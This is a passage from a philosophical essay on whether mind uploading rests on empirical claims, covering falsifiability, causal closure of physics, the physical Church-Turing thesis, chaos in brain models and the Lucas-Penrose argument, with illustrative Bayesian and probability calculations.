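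Each addition makes the result harder to dispute. Without the level of detail, a defender could respond to a failure by saying that the model needed finer parts. Without the criterion, people could argue indefinitely about whether a rough resemblance was good enough. The comparison with other mice allows for the fact that no mouse behaves exactly the same way twice, while still requiring the model to resemble this particular mouse. The budget and the date prevent a defender from replying that a bigger computer or another century would have made the difference.

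Sharpening the claim also shifts its subject somewhat, from minds to behaviour, so a model could meet the criterion and still leave open whether it had a mind. If 2045 passes without a working model, the sharp claim is false, but possibly only because the money ran out. Watkins quotes the physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem, who argued that when an experiment contradicts a prediction, it shows that at least one of the assumptions behind the prediction is wrong, but not which one.

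The forecast that somebody will build the model by 2045 is separate from the conditional claim that a model built to this specification will match the mouse. A cancelled project refutes the forecast but leaves the conditional claim untested. A completed model that behaves nothing like the mouse is evidence against the conditional claim, provided the team can rule out errors in the scan and the software.

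### An illustrative calculation

Watkins concludes that unlimited existence claims make no observable difference. Suppose a mermaid lives somewhere in a region. A search of the whole region will find her, and a search of a random tenth of it has a one in ten chance of finding her. If the area searched stays the same size as the region grows, that chance shrinks, and in an infinite region it is zero.

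This argument assumes that the mermaid is equally likely to be anywhere. Scientists who build brain models start with the arrangements they think most likely to work rather than searching at random, so a failure can be slight evidence against even the unlimited claim. Watkins also requires that a refuting observation logically contradict the claim, but evidence can make a claim less probable without contradicting it. By the looser standard that a claim is empirical if observation can raise or lower its probability, even the bare existence claim is slightly empirical.

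An example with invented numbers gives an idea of how slightly. Suppose somebody gives the sharp claim a probability of 0.5, and the team then tries a preliminary test on one region of the mouse's brain. The chance of passing is 0.6 if the sharp claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. By Bayes's rule,

probability after a pass = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.30 / 0.35 ≈ 0.86

probability after a failure = (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.20 / 0.65 ≈ 0.31.

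Now suppose that somebody else gives the bare existence claim the same starting probability of 0.5. Any particular attempt will probably fail even if the claim is true, because the right arrangement may be a different one. Let the chance of failure be 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.99 if it is false. Then

probability after a failure = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 0.475 / 0.970 ≈ 0.49.

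The failure has hardly changed the claim's probability. A pass would raise it to about 0.83, nearly as high as for the sharp claim, so the two claims differ almost entirely in how much a failure lowers their probability.

About 20 failures of this sort would count as much against the bare claim as one failure counts against the sharp claim, but only if the failures were independent. They might not be. If every team lacks the same measurements of living neurons, the twentieth failure is largely predictable from the first and adds very little evidence.

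One person should not normally give both claims the same starting probability, although doing so makes the comparison easy. If the sharp claim is true, and matching the mouse's behaviour counts as success, then the bare claim is also true. Anyone unsure which level of detail is enough should therefore find the bare claim more probable. It is more probable because it is compatible with more outcomes, and failures count for so little against it for the same reason.

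### Adding detail after a failure

When a brain model fails, its builders can always propose a more detailed one. This is often sensible, because a model that leaves out something that affects behaviour should fail, and builders learn what matters partly by leaving things out. But if they respond to every failure this way, no failed model will ever count against the claim that a mind can be reproduced from its physical parts.

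Popper discusses several ways to protect a theory from bad results, and each could be used to defend this claim if an attempted reproduction failed. Defenders could add a special assumption (that the copy needed another layer of detail), change a definition (by relaxing the meaning of "reproduce"), question the experimenter's reliability (by blaming the scan) or question the theorist's skill (by blaming the programmers). Any of these replies might be correct in a particular case. Popper accepts an added assumption only if it makes the theory more testable, and he requires scientists to judge the revised theory as if it were new.

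Popper's example of a bad addition to a theory is Fitzgerald and Lorentz's hypothesis that moving objects contract, which they introduced to reconcile their theory with an experiment by Michelson and Morley. Popper first wrote that the hypothesis had no testable consequences of its own. He later accepted a correction from the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum and said only that it was less testable than Einstein's special relativity. So a reasonable addition and an evasive one can differ only in degree.

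If a model mouse never switches from exploring to resting, its builders might suggest that they should have included a chemical that spreads between neurons. If they are right, a drug that blocks the chemical in living mice should produce the same fault. This is a new prediction that could prove false. The builders could strengthen their case by citing earlier evidence that the chemical affects rest, and by saying in advance what result would make them drop the idea. If they say only that the brain must be more complicated than they thought, they have predicted nothing. Popper similarly disregards the bare claim that someone may discover a derivation in future.

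The revised model has to succeed on behaviour that its builders did not use to adjust it. A better fit to the old data is not enough, because a model with more adjustable parts can fit almost anything. Popper quotes a warning from Black's chemistry lectures of 1803: "A nice adaptation of conditions will make almost any hypothesis agree with the phenomena."

People who add detail reasonably should also become less confident that any computer model will work. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that somebody assigns probabilities to the coarsest model that would be enough:

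- 0.3 for a model of neurons and their connections
- 0.3 for one that also includes the chemicals that spread between neurons
- 0.2 for one that includes individual molecules
- 0.2 for no computer model at all

This person starts with a probability of 0.8 that some computer model would work. If a model of neurons and connections clearly fails, the probability falls to 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.71. If a model that includes the chemicals also clearly fails, it falls to 0.2 / 0.4, or 0.5. Real failures would lower the probability less, because software errors and poor scans could explain some of them. Someone who moves to a finer level after each failure but stays at 0.8 is ignoring the evidence.

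If a model of a brain fails to reproduce a mind, defenders of the claim can say that the model needed more detail. They can't do this forever, since a model cannot include more detail than the physics of the brain contains. But long before that point, the model might be too large for any computer that people could build. The claim that some level of detail would be enough would then remain unrefuted because nobody could run the next test.

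## Whether the brain is only a law-governed physical system

If something nonphysical influences neurons, even a model of every molecule in the brain will get the brain's behaviour wrong. Chalmers's first premise, that the brain is a machine, requires its parts to obey laws, and people who hope to copy brains usually assume that these are the ordinary laws of physics. In the late 1950s, several philosophers argued about whether claims like this belong to science. They were discussing sensations, but the dispute brought out a difference between what the brain does and what the mind is.

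### Sensations and brain processes

The dispute began when U. T. Place's *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956) called the view that consciousness is a brain process "a reasonable scientific hypothesis". Many philosophers thought that logic alone refuted this view, because people can describe their pains without knowing anything about their brains. Place replied that "is" has two uses. "A square is an equilateral rectangle" is true by definition, while "His table is an old packing case" is true only because of what the table happens to be made of, which somebody has to find out by looking. He thought that "consciousness is a brain process" was like the sentence about the table.

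Consciousness is harder to check by looking, because introspection never reveals nerve impulses. Place compared it with lightning, which scientists identify with a motion of electric charges even though people cannot see the charges by watching a flash. Correlation alone would not justify this identification. The tides vary with the moon, but nobody thinks that a record of tides is a record of the moon. According to Place, scientists can identify lightning with moving charges because the charges explain why people see a flash. A physiologist who wants to identify experiences with brain processes must similarly use those processes to explain what people report. If someone says that a stationary light seems to move, the physiologist should find the sort of brain process that normally occurs when that person watches a moving object.

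Smart (1959), in *Sensations and Brain Processes*, defended the same theory but thought Place was only partly right about its status. Whether experiences are processes in the brain, the heart or the liver is an empirical question, and the evidence overwhelmingly favours the brain. Epiphenomenalists, however, hold that brain processes cause experiences but are not identical to them, and that experiences have no effects. They expect the same brain activity and the same reports as materialists. Smart concluded that "no conceivable experiment" could decide between the two views. He compared the epiphenomenalist to Philip Gosse, a nineteenth-century naturalist who held that the earth began about 4000 BC with fossils already in its rocks. Gosse's theory fits all possible evidence but leaves millions of facts about the rocks unexplained.

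So Smart relied on simplicity. An epiphenomenalist needs many basic laws, each connecting a kind of experience with a configuration of perhaps billions of neurons. Smart expected physicists to discover new basic laws, but he expected them to be about simple constituents. He said that laws about enormous configurations had a queer "smell". He admitted that this part of his paper was "largely a confession of faith".

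His complaint applies to two very different kinds of law. A law that attaches an experience to a pattern of neurons and changes nothing else would be undetectable, as he says. A law that made neurons fire differently whenever billions of them formed a certain pattern would seem just as odd, but experimenters could in principle detect it.

Replying in *Materialism as a Scientific Hypothesis* (1960), Place agreed that people need a rule for deciding when two sets of observations are of one event, and that no experiment can supply it. But he argued that once they accept a rule, such as his own about explaining reports, it is "a purely empirical issue" whether any brain process satisfies it. He acknowledged that nobody had yet found such a process. If physiologists did, an epiphenomenalist could still disagree only by rejecting the rule, and Place expected "the real battle" to be over whether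 to accept it.

Smart has the stronger argument about epiphenomenalism. An epiphenomenalist would also expect physiologists to find a brain process that explains every report, so the matter would be settled by the rule rather than the discovery. But Place is right that his hypothesis could have failed. Physiologists might have discovered that nothing in the brain accounts for what people say about their experiences. That would have counted against epiphenomenalism as much as materialism, because both hold that the brain produces the reports on its own. Anyone who wants to copy a brain's behaviour needs only this shared prediction to be true.

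### The unity of science

Oppenheim and Putnam defended a similar but broader claim in *Unity of Science as a Working Hypothesis* (1958). They arranged the objects of science in six levels: elementary particles, atoms, molecules, cells, multicellular living things and social groups. They hypothesised that scientists can eventually explain the behaviour of things at each level using theories about the level below. They called this micro-reduction. The lower-level theory must explain every observation that the higher-level one explains and be at least as well systematised. Unlike Yudkowsky, who argued for reductionism by reflection, they said their hypothesis "can only be justified on empirical grounds".

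Oppenheim and Putnam also kept reduction from becoming trivial by giving each level a fixed list of properties, the ones that scientists already use at that level. Without such a list, somebody could invent a property called "Tran", which an atom has if it belongs to a transparent substance, and then explain why water is transparent by saying that its atoms have Tran. The list also deals with the modified Game of Life, in which a programmer could merge a special rule for gliders into one complicated rule for cells. If the permitted cell properties are fixed in advance, the merged rule no longer counts as a reduction.

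Oppenheim and Putnam's evidence was uneven. Crick and Watson's model of DNA explained how cells copy genetic information, which is an impressive reduction of cells to molecules. For the step from cells to whole animals, they relied partly on McCulloch and Pitts's networks of idealised neurons. These networks could carry out logical operations, but they had about ten thousand elements, compared with an estimated ten billion neurons in a brain, and physiologists had not yet checked whether brains contained anything similar. Oppenheim and Putnam thought the alternatives were worse. Vitalists held that living things contain a special force or principle that other matter lacks, but their view gave no testable predictions.

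Oppenheim and Putnam said their hypothesis would fail if scientists needed some properties to explain living things but nothing else, and so had to split their concepts into two unrelated sets. But the hypothesis is about what scientists will manage to explain, and a brain could obey the ordinary laws of physics in every detail even if nobody ever reduced psychology to biology. A later argument for physicalism avoids this problem because it relies on causes rather than theories.

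### The causal argument

The argument uses causal closure, the thesis that physical events have physical causes. In the form that Papineau (2005), in *Causal Closure of the Physical Domain*, discusses, it runs roughly as follows:

1. If anything is a sufficient and immediate cause of a physical effect, then something physical is.
2. Mental events have physical effects. For example, someone's thoughts can lead to letters appearing on a screen.
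3. These effects do not routinely have two separate sufficient causes.
4. So mental events are physical, or at least physical events fix them.

The wording of premise 1 rules out several ways a nonphysical cause could play a part. The physical cause must be sufficient, since otherwise a nonphysical cause might also be needed, and immediate, since otherwise it might work through a nonphysical intermediary. The opening condition allows for quantum mechanics, in which some events have no sufficient cause. Papineau says that physical causes still fix the probabilities of those events. If so, a soul could not act by choosing the outcomes of random events in the brain, because its choices would change the probabilities.

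An effect is overdetermined when it has two sufficient causes. In Papineau's example, a bullet and a bolt of lightning strike a man at the same moment, and either alone would have killed him. Such coincidences happen, but rarely. If a nonphysical mind and a physical brain were each sufficient for everything people do, something would have to explain why the two causes always occur together. This problem does not arise if the physical event fixes the mental one, as when a physical state realises a functional state such as pain. The conclusion therefore allows for physicalists who do not strictly identify mental properties with physical ones.

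Epiphenomenalists escape the argument by denying premise 2, but their view implies that nobody's pain ever makes them say "that hurts". *In Defence of Interactionism*, a thesis by a dualist who thinks that experiences do affect the brain, adds that, on the epiphenomenalist view, what justifies people's judgements about their experiences doesn't depend on those experiences. Denying premise 2 doesn't undermine brain emulation, because a brain model relies on premise 1, which epiphenomenalists can accept entirely.

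Even premise 1 may not be enough. *Emergence, Downwards Causation and the Completeness of Physics* argues that the usual formulations of completeness do not exclude emergent causes that act downwards on the parts of a system. Suppose again that an extra law operates only in large networks of cells. A certain arrangement of neurons might then be sufficient to raise an arm, but only because the extra law gives that arrangement a power its parts do not otherwise have. The cause would still consist only of neurons. The paper proposes a stricter principle, "strong completeness", and notes that it needs additional evidence. Anyone who models a brain from the known behaviour of its parts needs a principle of roughly this strength. Chalmers's premise (i) is not strong enough, because a brain subject to the extra law would still be a law-governed machine.

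### How vital and mental forces disappeared

Papineau says that closure is not a priori, and he supports this with a history of physicists' theories, several of which would have let a nonphysical mind act on the body.

René Descartes thought that nature conserves "amount of motion", which is mass multiplied by speed. Speed has no direction, so a mind could steer particles in the brain without changing the total. Suppose it turns a particle's velocity from (3, 4) to (4, 3). The speed is 5 before and after, because √(3² + 4²) = √(4² + 3²) = 5. Gottfried Leibniz replaced Descartes's law with two others, conservation of kinetic energy and conservation of momentum, which is mass multiplied by velocity. The turn leaves the particle's kinetic energy unchanged, but it changes the momentum from (3m, 4m) to (4m, 3m), where m is the particle's mass. This violates conservation of momentum, because nothing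 else changes to compensate. In Leibniz's physics, earlier physical states fixed all later ones. He still held that the mind is not physical, but thought that mind and body never affect each other and that God had arranged for them to keep in step.

Isaac Newton's physics again left room for the mind to affect matter. Leibniz had allowed only collisions to change how things move, whereas Newton allowed forces such as gravity and set no limit on what other forces there might be. His followers added magnetic and chemical forces, and also vital forces in living bodies and mental forces in sentient ones. By the middle of the nineteenth century physicists had concluded that all forces conserve the total of kinetic and potential energy. This ruled out forces that obeyed no law, but not mental forces, since a mental force could take kinetic energy from particles, store it as "nervous energy", and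 return it later.

In Papineau's account, physiology changed most scientists' minds. From the late nineteenth century, researchers learned a great deal about nerves and muscles, and later about processes inside cells, and found nothing that required forces beyond the familiar physical and chemical ones. *Papineau on the Rise of Physicalism* (2011), a blog post about an earlier paper by Papineau, reports his view that the evidence became overwhelming only in the middle of the twentieth century. The post adds that he sometimes speculates about the history.

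Scientists have treated closure as an empirical hypothesis. They once took vital and mental forces seriously, and gave them up after looking for their effects and finding none.

Failing to find something is strong evidence against it only if the search would probably have found it. Biochemists have studied the inside of cells so thoroughly that they would almost certainly have found a vital force with large effects there. The evidence is weaker against a force that acts only in a large, working, conscious brain. Most of the detailed measurements come from single cells, slices of tissue and small groups of neurons, and nobody has measured every influence on every neuron while a person makes a decision.

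Some philosophers try to fill this gap by deducing closure from the conservation laws, an argument that *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* describes as frequently advanced. Energy stays constant in a system that nothing outside it affects, but a dualist who thinks that a nonphysical mind affects the brain denies that the brain, even together with its physical surroundings, is such a system. An argument that assumes physical energy stays constant there therefore assumes most of what the dualist disputes. The conservation laws do help clarify what an outside influence might look like, since energy or momentum might appear in the brain from no physical source.

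### What an outside influence would have to change

In *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics* (2021), the physicist Sean Carroll argues from the Core Theory, Frank Wilczek's name for the physics of the known particles and forces, including gravity when it is weak. Brains consist of electrons and atomic nuclei at modest energies, well within the range where physicists have tested this theory. Anything that influences a neuron must influence those electrons and nuclei, so the argument does not depend on anyone having searched the whole brain.

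Undiscovered particles may well exist, but those that remain possible interact too weakly with ordinary matter, or decay too quickly, to affect what a brain does. In quantum field theory, the framework of modern particle physics, the ways particles can interact are linked, so if a new particle could push electrons around, collisions between electrons and their antiparticles could create it. A force strong enough to affect neurons should therefore have shown up in accelerators or in precise laboratory tests of known forces.

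The laws themselves could also be different in brains. Carroll challenges dualists to say how. The Core Theory's equation specifies how an electron responds to the fields around it, and it has no term for whether the electron is part of someone who is thinking. A dualist who believes the mind influences matter has to add one and explain why an equation so successful elsewhere fails in brains.

The accelerator experiments Carroll relies on are direct evidence against new forces that act on electrons everywhere. They are only indirect evidence against an influence that acts on electrons only inside conscious brains, because no accelerator contains such a brain. His argument against that influence therefore depends on how reluctant people should be to complicate a law that has worked everywhere else. They should be very reluctant, because such exceptions have often turned out to be unnecessary.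 But this is a judgement about prior probability, like Smart's remark about smell, though with far better physics behind it.

A dualism in which the mind affects the brain predicts that, somewhere between the sense organs and the muscles, neurons behave differently from how their physical state and surroundings alone would make them behave. The difference might be small. A neuron passes a signal to another by releasing a packet of chemicals, and the release is partly random. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certain neuron has a 0.30 chance of releasing a packet under physical laws alone, and that a nonphysical decision raises the chance to 0.31. In n trials, the standard error of the observed rate is about √(0.30 × 0.70 / n), so it would take about 19,000 trials for the difference of 0.01 to equal three standard errors.

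Collecting 19,000 trials would be easier than establishing that the physical probability was 0.30 and not 0.31, which the experimenters would also need to do. Nobody can calculate it that exactly for a living cell. They could compare trials in which the person is deciding with trials in which the person is not, but the brain's physical state would also differ between them. A small influence could therefore go undetected for a long time.

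A dualist might suggest that the mind coordinates cells without changing any cell's average rate of release. Experiments could in principle detect this too. If two cells each have a 0.30 chance of releasing a packet, both will release one 9 percent of the time when they are independent, but 30 percent of the time when the mind makes them always act together. Physical causes can also link the cells, so experimenters would have to rule these out before attributing the coordination to the mind.

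A detailed emulation would be another test. If it included everything known physics requires and still went wrong whenever the original person made a choice, an outside influence would become a serious possibility, though errors in the scan would be a more likely explanation at first.

### Laws outside the laboratory

Some philosophers of science think arguments like Carroll's go too far. Tahko, in *Unity of Science*, remarks that "(almost) no one likes reductionism" nowadays and that pluralism is driving the field. Nancy Cartwright, in *The Dappled World* (1999), argues that physicists confirm their laws in controlled conditions, shielded from disturbances, which does not show that the laws hold everywhere. In an example she borrows from Otto Neurath, the wind carries a banknote across a city square, and no physicist can calculate where it will land. Believers in universal laws insist that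 the sum of the forces still determines its path, and Cartwright asks what justifies that claim. John Dupré, in *The Disorder of Things* (1993), also denies that success with simple, isolated systems supports the causal completeness of physics. A working brain is more complex and less isolated than those systems.

Physicists fail to predict the banknote's path because they do not know the wind at every point, and they would fail in the same way whether or not the laws of physics governed its motion. Their failure is therefore poor evidence that the laws break down, but, as Cartwright points out, it is also poor evidence that they hold.

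The way people use experiments is better evidence. *Fundamental Laws and the Completeness of Physics* draws on the philosopher Roy Bhaskar to argue about whether knowledge from controlled settings can be general. Bhaskar observed that experimenters shield a system to study something that also operates without the shield. Otherwise the experiment would have little point, and we couldn't explain why engineers can use its results. Cartwright can accept part of this, because she agrees that causes carry over from the laboratory to the world. She doubts only that the laws of physics cover everything that happens there.

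Physics has also been tested in living brains, not only in laboratory vacuums. Magnetic resonance imaging relies on hydrogen nuclei in a living, thinking person's head responding to magnetic fields much as they do in a bottle of water. If nuclei behaved noticeably differently in conscious brains, the images would be distorted. Scanners test only a few physical properties, to limited precision, as do electrodes that record from patients' neurons. Still, these instruments extend the tested range of physics into the brain, where Cartwright and Dupré say that confidence in physical laws is an extrapolation. It partly still is, so their objection is a reason to hold the premise with less than certainty, but they have not produced a case in which particles inside a complex system violate the laws that hold outside it.

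### What "physical" means

Carl Hempel raised a difficulty about the meaning of "physical" that no measurement will resolve. If the word means whatever current physics describes, closure is probably false, because physicists will probably discover new kinds of cause. If it means whatever an ideal future physics will describe, nobody knows what closure excludes, since that physics might even include minds.

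Papineau thinks "physical" can be defined in several ways that avoid this problem. It can mean "neither essentially mental nor biological". Closure is then the claim that nothing essentially mental or vital is needed to explain physical effects, and the discovery of an ordinary new particle would not refute it. The word can also cover anything of the same general kind as the things in current physics, which exist throughout space and time and obey simple mathematical laws. On a third definition, "physical" means microscopic, and closure is the claim that combinations of microscopic causes account for every microscopic effect.

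*The Completeness of Physics* (Spurrett, 1999) combines a definition with a prediction. Spurrett defines the physical as whatever is needed to determine the likelihood of effects that everybody already counts as physical, such as the movement of an arm. He then predicts that chemical, biological and psychological factors will not be needed. Without the prediction, the definition would make anything that moves an arm physical, including a soul. *What Physical Properties Are* (Spurrett, 2001) argues that people should choose a definition to suit the issue and stop asking for one that covers every purpose.

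Someone who builds a brain model needs to know whether the measurable states and interactions of small parts settle what the brain does. Under the microscopic definition, closure means that they do. If a new particle turned out to affect the brain, closure in this sense would still hold, but existing models would be wrong.

Bas van Fraassen suspects that no definition of materialism will commit materialists to any particular claim. In *Science, Materialism, and False Consciousness* (1995), he considers two options for them, treating materialism as a scientific hypothesis or committing themselves to "whatever it takes". Materialists once held that matter acts only by contact, but later accepted gravity and fields as material. If they would accept anything science might require, then materialism has no fixed content. Van Fraassen calls such a position a stance, an attitude or policy towards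 science, and thinks materialists are under an illusion when they present it as a factual belief.

Spurrett (2017), in *Physicalism as an empirical hypothesis*, replies that people need not choose between committing to current physics and accepting anything at all. The changes that materialists have accepted so far are consistent with materialism "when appropriately characterized". Gravity, for example, was a surprise, but it is not a mental force, and it acts on stones and planets as well as on people.

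Van Fraassen's charge may still be true of particular people. A materialist can answer it by saying in advance what would change their mind. If researchers found a force that acts only when somebody makes a decision, and that depends on what the decision is about, closure would be false under Papineau's first definition. A materialist who then called the force a new branch of physics would show that van Fraassen was right about them. Whatever the force was called, it would still be missing from the model builders' model.

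### Causal emergence

Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi (2013) seem to challenge premise (i) from another direction. In *Quantifying Causal Emergence Shows That Macro Can Beat Micro*, they argue that a coarse description of a system can capture more causation than a detailed one. If there can be more causation at the level of thoughts than at the level of neurons, it may look as if the neurons do not determine everything.

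Their measure is effective information. Put a system into each of its possible states equally often, let it take one step, and ask how many bits of information the result gives about the starting state. In symbols,

effective information = H(result) − H(result | starting state),

where H measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose a system has eight states. From any of states 1 to 7 it jumps at random to one of those seven, and from state 8 it stays in state 8. If all eight starting states are equally common, so are all eight results, and H(result) is 3 bits. Someone who knows the starting state is still uncertain by log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits, in seven cases out of eight, which averages 2.46 bits. The effective information is 3 − 2.46 = 0.54 bits.

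If we treat states 1 to 7 as one state, A, and call state 8 B, then A always leads to A and B always leads to B. Starting in A and B equally often gives exactly 1 bit, which is more than the eight-state description gives.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson disputed the idea in a 2017 blog post, *Higher-Level Causation Exists (But I Wish It Didn't)*. A reductionist can point out that the two calculations start the system in different ways. The detailed version starts it in state 8 in one trial in eight, while the coarse version does so in one trial in two. If the detailed version also starts in state 8 in half its trials and divides the rest among the other seven states, it yields 1 bit as well. Someone who knows the detailed rules can also predict everything the coarse description predicts, since the coarse rules follow from them.

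Hoel's result is therefore about explanation. If somebody asks why the system is still in A, "because it was in A" is a better answer than "because it was in state 5", since any of the other six states in A would have had the same result. For the same reason, citing a belief may explain an action better than listing neurons would. But this sort of emergence would not surprise someone who could follow every neuron, and a model that got the neurons right would reproduce it automatically.

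An extra law for large networks would be a more radical kind of emergence, because it would change how the neurons themselves behave. Researchers could establish such a law only by observing neurons deviate from the rules they usually follow, not by comparing amounts of effective information.

### What is empirical in premise (i)

Philosophers usually state causal closure as the claim that every physical effect has some sufficient physical cause. Like the reproduction claim, this all-and-some claim becomes refutable when somebody specifies the "some", for example by claiming that the laws already confirmed for electrons, nuclei and electromagnetic fields fix the probability of everything a neuron does. Margitay, in a dispute about the philosopher Michael Polanyi, similarly contrasts the metaphysical thesis of causal closure with a "semi-empirical" thesis about the completeness of physical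 theories.

The sharpened version is empirical, and the evidence for it is very good. Physiology supports it for cells, and particle physics supports it for what cells are made of. The evidence is weakest for whole working brains, where it depends on extending laws from simpler systems. A reproducible failure of those laws in living tissue would be strong evidence against the sharpened version. Premise (i) as Chalmers states it is weaker, since it requires only that the brain obey some laws. Someone who wants to emulate a brain needs the sharpened version, or a replacement that includes whatever laws it left out.

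The claim that the brain is *only* a physical system goes further, because it also rules out experiences that accompany brain processes but have no effects. Smart was right that no experiment can rule those out, and people who reject them appeal to simplicity. But the emulation argument does not require rejecting them. An epiphenomenalist and a materialist should give the same odds that an accurate model of a person's brain will talk as that person does, even if they disagree about whether it feels anything.

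## Whether a physical brain can be simulated by a computer

In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing argued that if brains are machines, a suitably programmed digital computer will behave like a brain. He then admitted that his argument also assumes the brain's behaviour is "in principle predictable by calculation", which people could reasonably challenge. The astronomer Arthur Eddington had argued that quantum indeterminacy makes such prediction impossible. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, quotes the talk as a sign that Turing was less certain about minds and machines than many of his admirers are.

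Turing was right to treat this as a separate assumption. Suppose that all possible computer programs are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and that physicists find a crystal that flashes on day n if and only if program n would eventually stop running. The crystal would be physical and would obey a fixed law, but no computer could predict all its flashes, because Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to work out, for every program, whether it will stop. A brain with such crystals in its cells would still be a machine in Chalmers's sense.

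A computer might be able to simulate a brain even if the brain were not purely physical. If a nonphysical soul affected it according to a simple rule, programmers could add the rule to their model. Chalmers sees little reason to think that consciousness could not be emulated, even if it helps to cause behaviour.

### The physical Church-Turing thesis

People who expect computers to simulate brains usually rely on the physical Church-Turing thesis, which states that an ordinary computer with enough time and memory can simulate any physical process to any desired accuracy. In the 1930s, Turing and the logician Alonzo Church proposed only that a computer can do any calculation that a person could do by following fixed rules with pencil and paper. Their proposal does not imply that a computer can simulate crystals or neurons, which may not follow such rules.

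The thesis includes the words "to any desired accuracy" because a computer stores only a finite number of digits, while physical quantities seem to vary continuously. Where nature is random, the computer has to reproduce the probabilities. For example, it can generate radioactive decay times that follow the right distribution, though it cannot predict when a particular atom will decay.

The main evidence for the thesis is the history of physics. Aaronson points out that a computer can simulate every law physicists have discovered over the centuries, given the starting conditions. This is good evidence, although physicists look for laws they can calculate with and might not recognise an uncomputable one.

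The thesis is an all-and-some claim (for every process, some program simulates it). No list of observations could strictly contradict it, for the same reason that no test could prove Fallenstein's imagined machine is a hypercomputer. But observations could make the thesis very improbable. If the crystal flashed for thousands of programs that had seemed likely to run forever, and every one of them later stopped, people would have good reason to think its behaviour was uncomputable. Physicists might also confirm a new theory, and mathematicians might then prove that no computer can solve its equations even approximately.

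Someone who wants to emulate a brain can rely on the narrower claim that computers can simulate the known laws for electrons, nuclei and electromagnetic fields, and that those laws are the ones that matter in neurons. This claim could hold even if the physics of black holes turned out to be uncomputable.

### From particles to a brain

Chalmers derives premise (ii), that we will have the capacity to emulate the brain, from two claims about microphysical processes. The first is that a computer can simulate them as closely as anyone likes, which is the physical Church-Turing thesis applied to microphysics. The second is that such a simulation can emulate any machine. This is sound if the whole obeys no laws beyond those of its parts, which is the strong form of causal closure that brain modellers need anyway.

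This reasoning shows at most that emulation is possible in principle, and simulating particles directly takes enormous computing resources. An ordinary computer that stores the full quantum state of n particles, each with two basic states, generally needs 2ⁿ numbers. For 300 particles that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and a brain has vastly more than 300 particles. A quantum computer could avoid storing all these numbers, but nobody expects to emulate a brain electron by electron. Emulating a brain in practice therefore depends on scale separation, the existence of a coarser description that predicts behaviour well enough. Chalmers also supports the premise by citing the steady progress of biology and computing, which is more relevant to whether brains can be emulated in practice.

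### Small errors that grow

Even an accurate simulation of the parts could go wrong if small errors grow quickly, as they do in chaotic systems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a brain model starts with an error of one part in a billion and that the error doubles every 10 milliseconds. After t milliseconds,

error = 10⁻⁹ × 2^(t/10).

Thirty doublings multiply the error by 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion. So after about 300 milliseconds the error is as large as the quantity the model was meant to track. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely delays the failure by only ten doublings, or 100 milliseconds.

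The model can then no longer predict exactly what the brain will do, but it may still show the brain's typical behaviour. A simple example is repeatedly doubling a number between 0 and 1 and dropping the whole-number part, so that 0.3 becomes 0.6, then 0.2, then 0.4. Two starting numbers that differ by a billionth give unrelated sequences after about 30 steps. Yet for almost every starting number, half of the numbers in the sequence are below 0.5 in the long run.

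A careless simulation can destroy even this regularity. A computer that keeps 50 binary digits of the number loses one at every doubling. If the program fills the gap with zeros, the number reaches exactly 0 within 50 steps and stays there, which almost no genuine sequence does. Filling the gap with random digits instead gives the right proportions. Chaos therefore doesn't prevent a model from reproducing typical behaviour, provided that the model's errors act like the brain's own noise, which its builders would have to check.

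Aaronson notes that the weather is chaotic, but forecasters can still give well-calibrated probabilities for it. Sandberg and Bostrom's test for a copied brain requires no more than this kind of probabilistic accuracy, since the copy only has to behave as the original might have under the same noise.

### Complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that AI systems cannot adequately model complex dynamical systems, which Simon (2023), in a review, identifies as the central claim of their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They regard the human brain as such a system, and conclude that machines will never have general intelligence and that trying to upload minds is a waste of time. According to the University at Buffalo's *Routledge publishes book by Barry Smith and Jobst Landgrebe*, they hold that general AI is mathematically impossible, just as a perpetual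 motion machine is physically impossible.

The computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport replied in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that they had shown only a practical impossibility, given current mathematical techniques, not a logical one. He added that they had not ruled out other kinds of theory, and that a perfect model may be unnecessary or even unhelpful.

Like a model of a complex system, a perpetual motion machine is logically possible, but nobody can build one because it would violate the conservation of energy. The distinction between practical and logical impossibility therefore does not fully answer the comparison with perpetual motion. But the comparison works only if an equally firm principle rules out models of complex systems. The mathematics of chaos rules out exact long-range prediction, but a model that fails at this can still get typical behaviour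 right, as the doubling example shows.

Rapaport's point about perfection is stronger, because premise (ii) requires only that an emulation replicate the brain's approximate patterns of behaviour. Much depends on what Landgrebe and Smith mean by "adequately". If an adequate model must predict every future state, they are right about brains, but emulation does not require such a model. If it must only behave as the system typically does, some complex systems have adequate models for some purposes, and people have to find out which by trying. Stock markets are a discouraging example, but economists cannot scan and simulate every trader, whereas brain emulation would start from a detailed record of the brain's parts. Whether anyone can obtain a good enough record is an empirical question.

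### Gödel's theorem and the limits of machines

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that human minds can do something no machine can. Penrose later developed the argument. It relies on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that any consistent set of mechanical rules for proving statements of arithmetic leaves some true ones unproved. In Aaronson's summary, it runs roughly as follows:

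1. Let M be a machine that judges mathematical statements. It never makes a mistake, though it sometimes answers "I don't know".
2. Using M's code, construct a statement S that amounts to "M will never affirm this statement".
3. If M affirmed S, then S would be false and M would have made a mistake. So M never affirms S, which means that S is true.
4. People can see that S is true, but M cannot affirm it. So people can do something that M cannot.

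Since M could be any machine of this sort, Lucas and Penrose conclude that none of them matches the human mind.

The problem is step 4, not Gödel's theorem. The reasoning shows only that *if* M never errs, then S is true, and a machine could work that out as well. To conclude that S is true, a person must also know that M never errs, and it is hard to see how anyone could know this about a machine as complicated as a brain.

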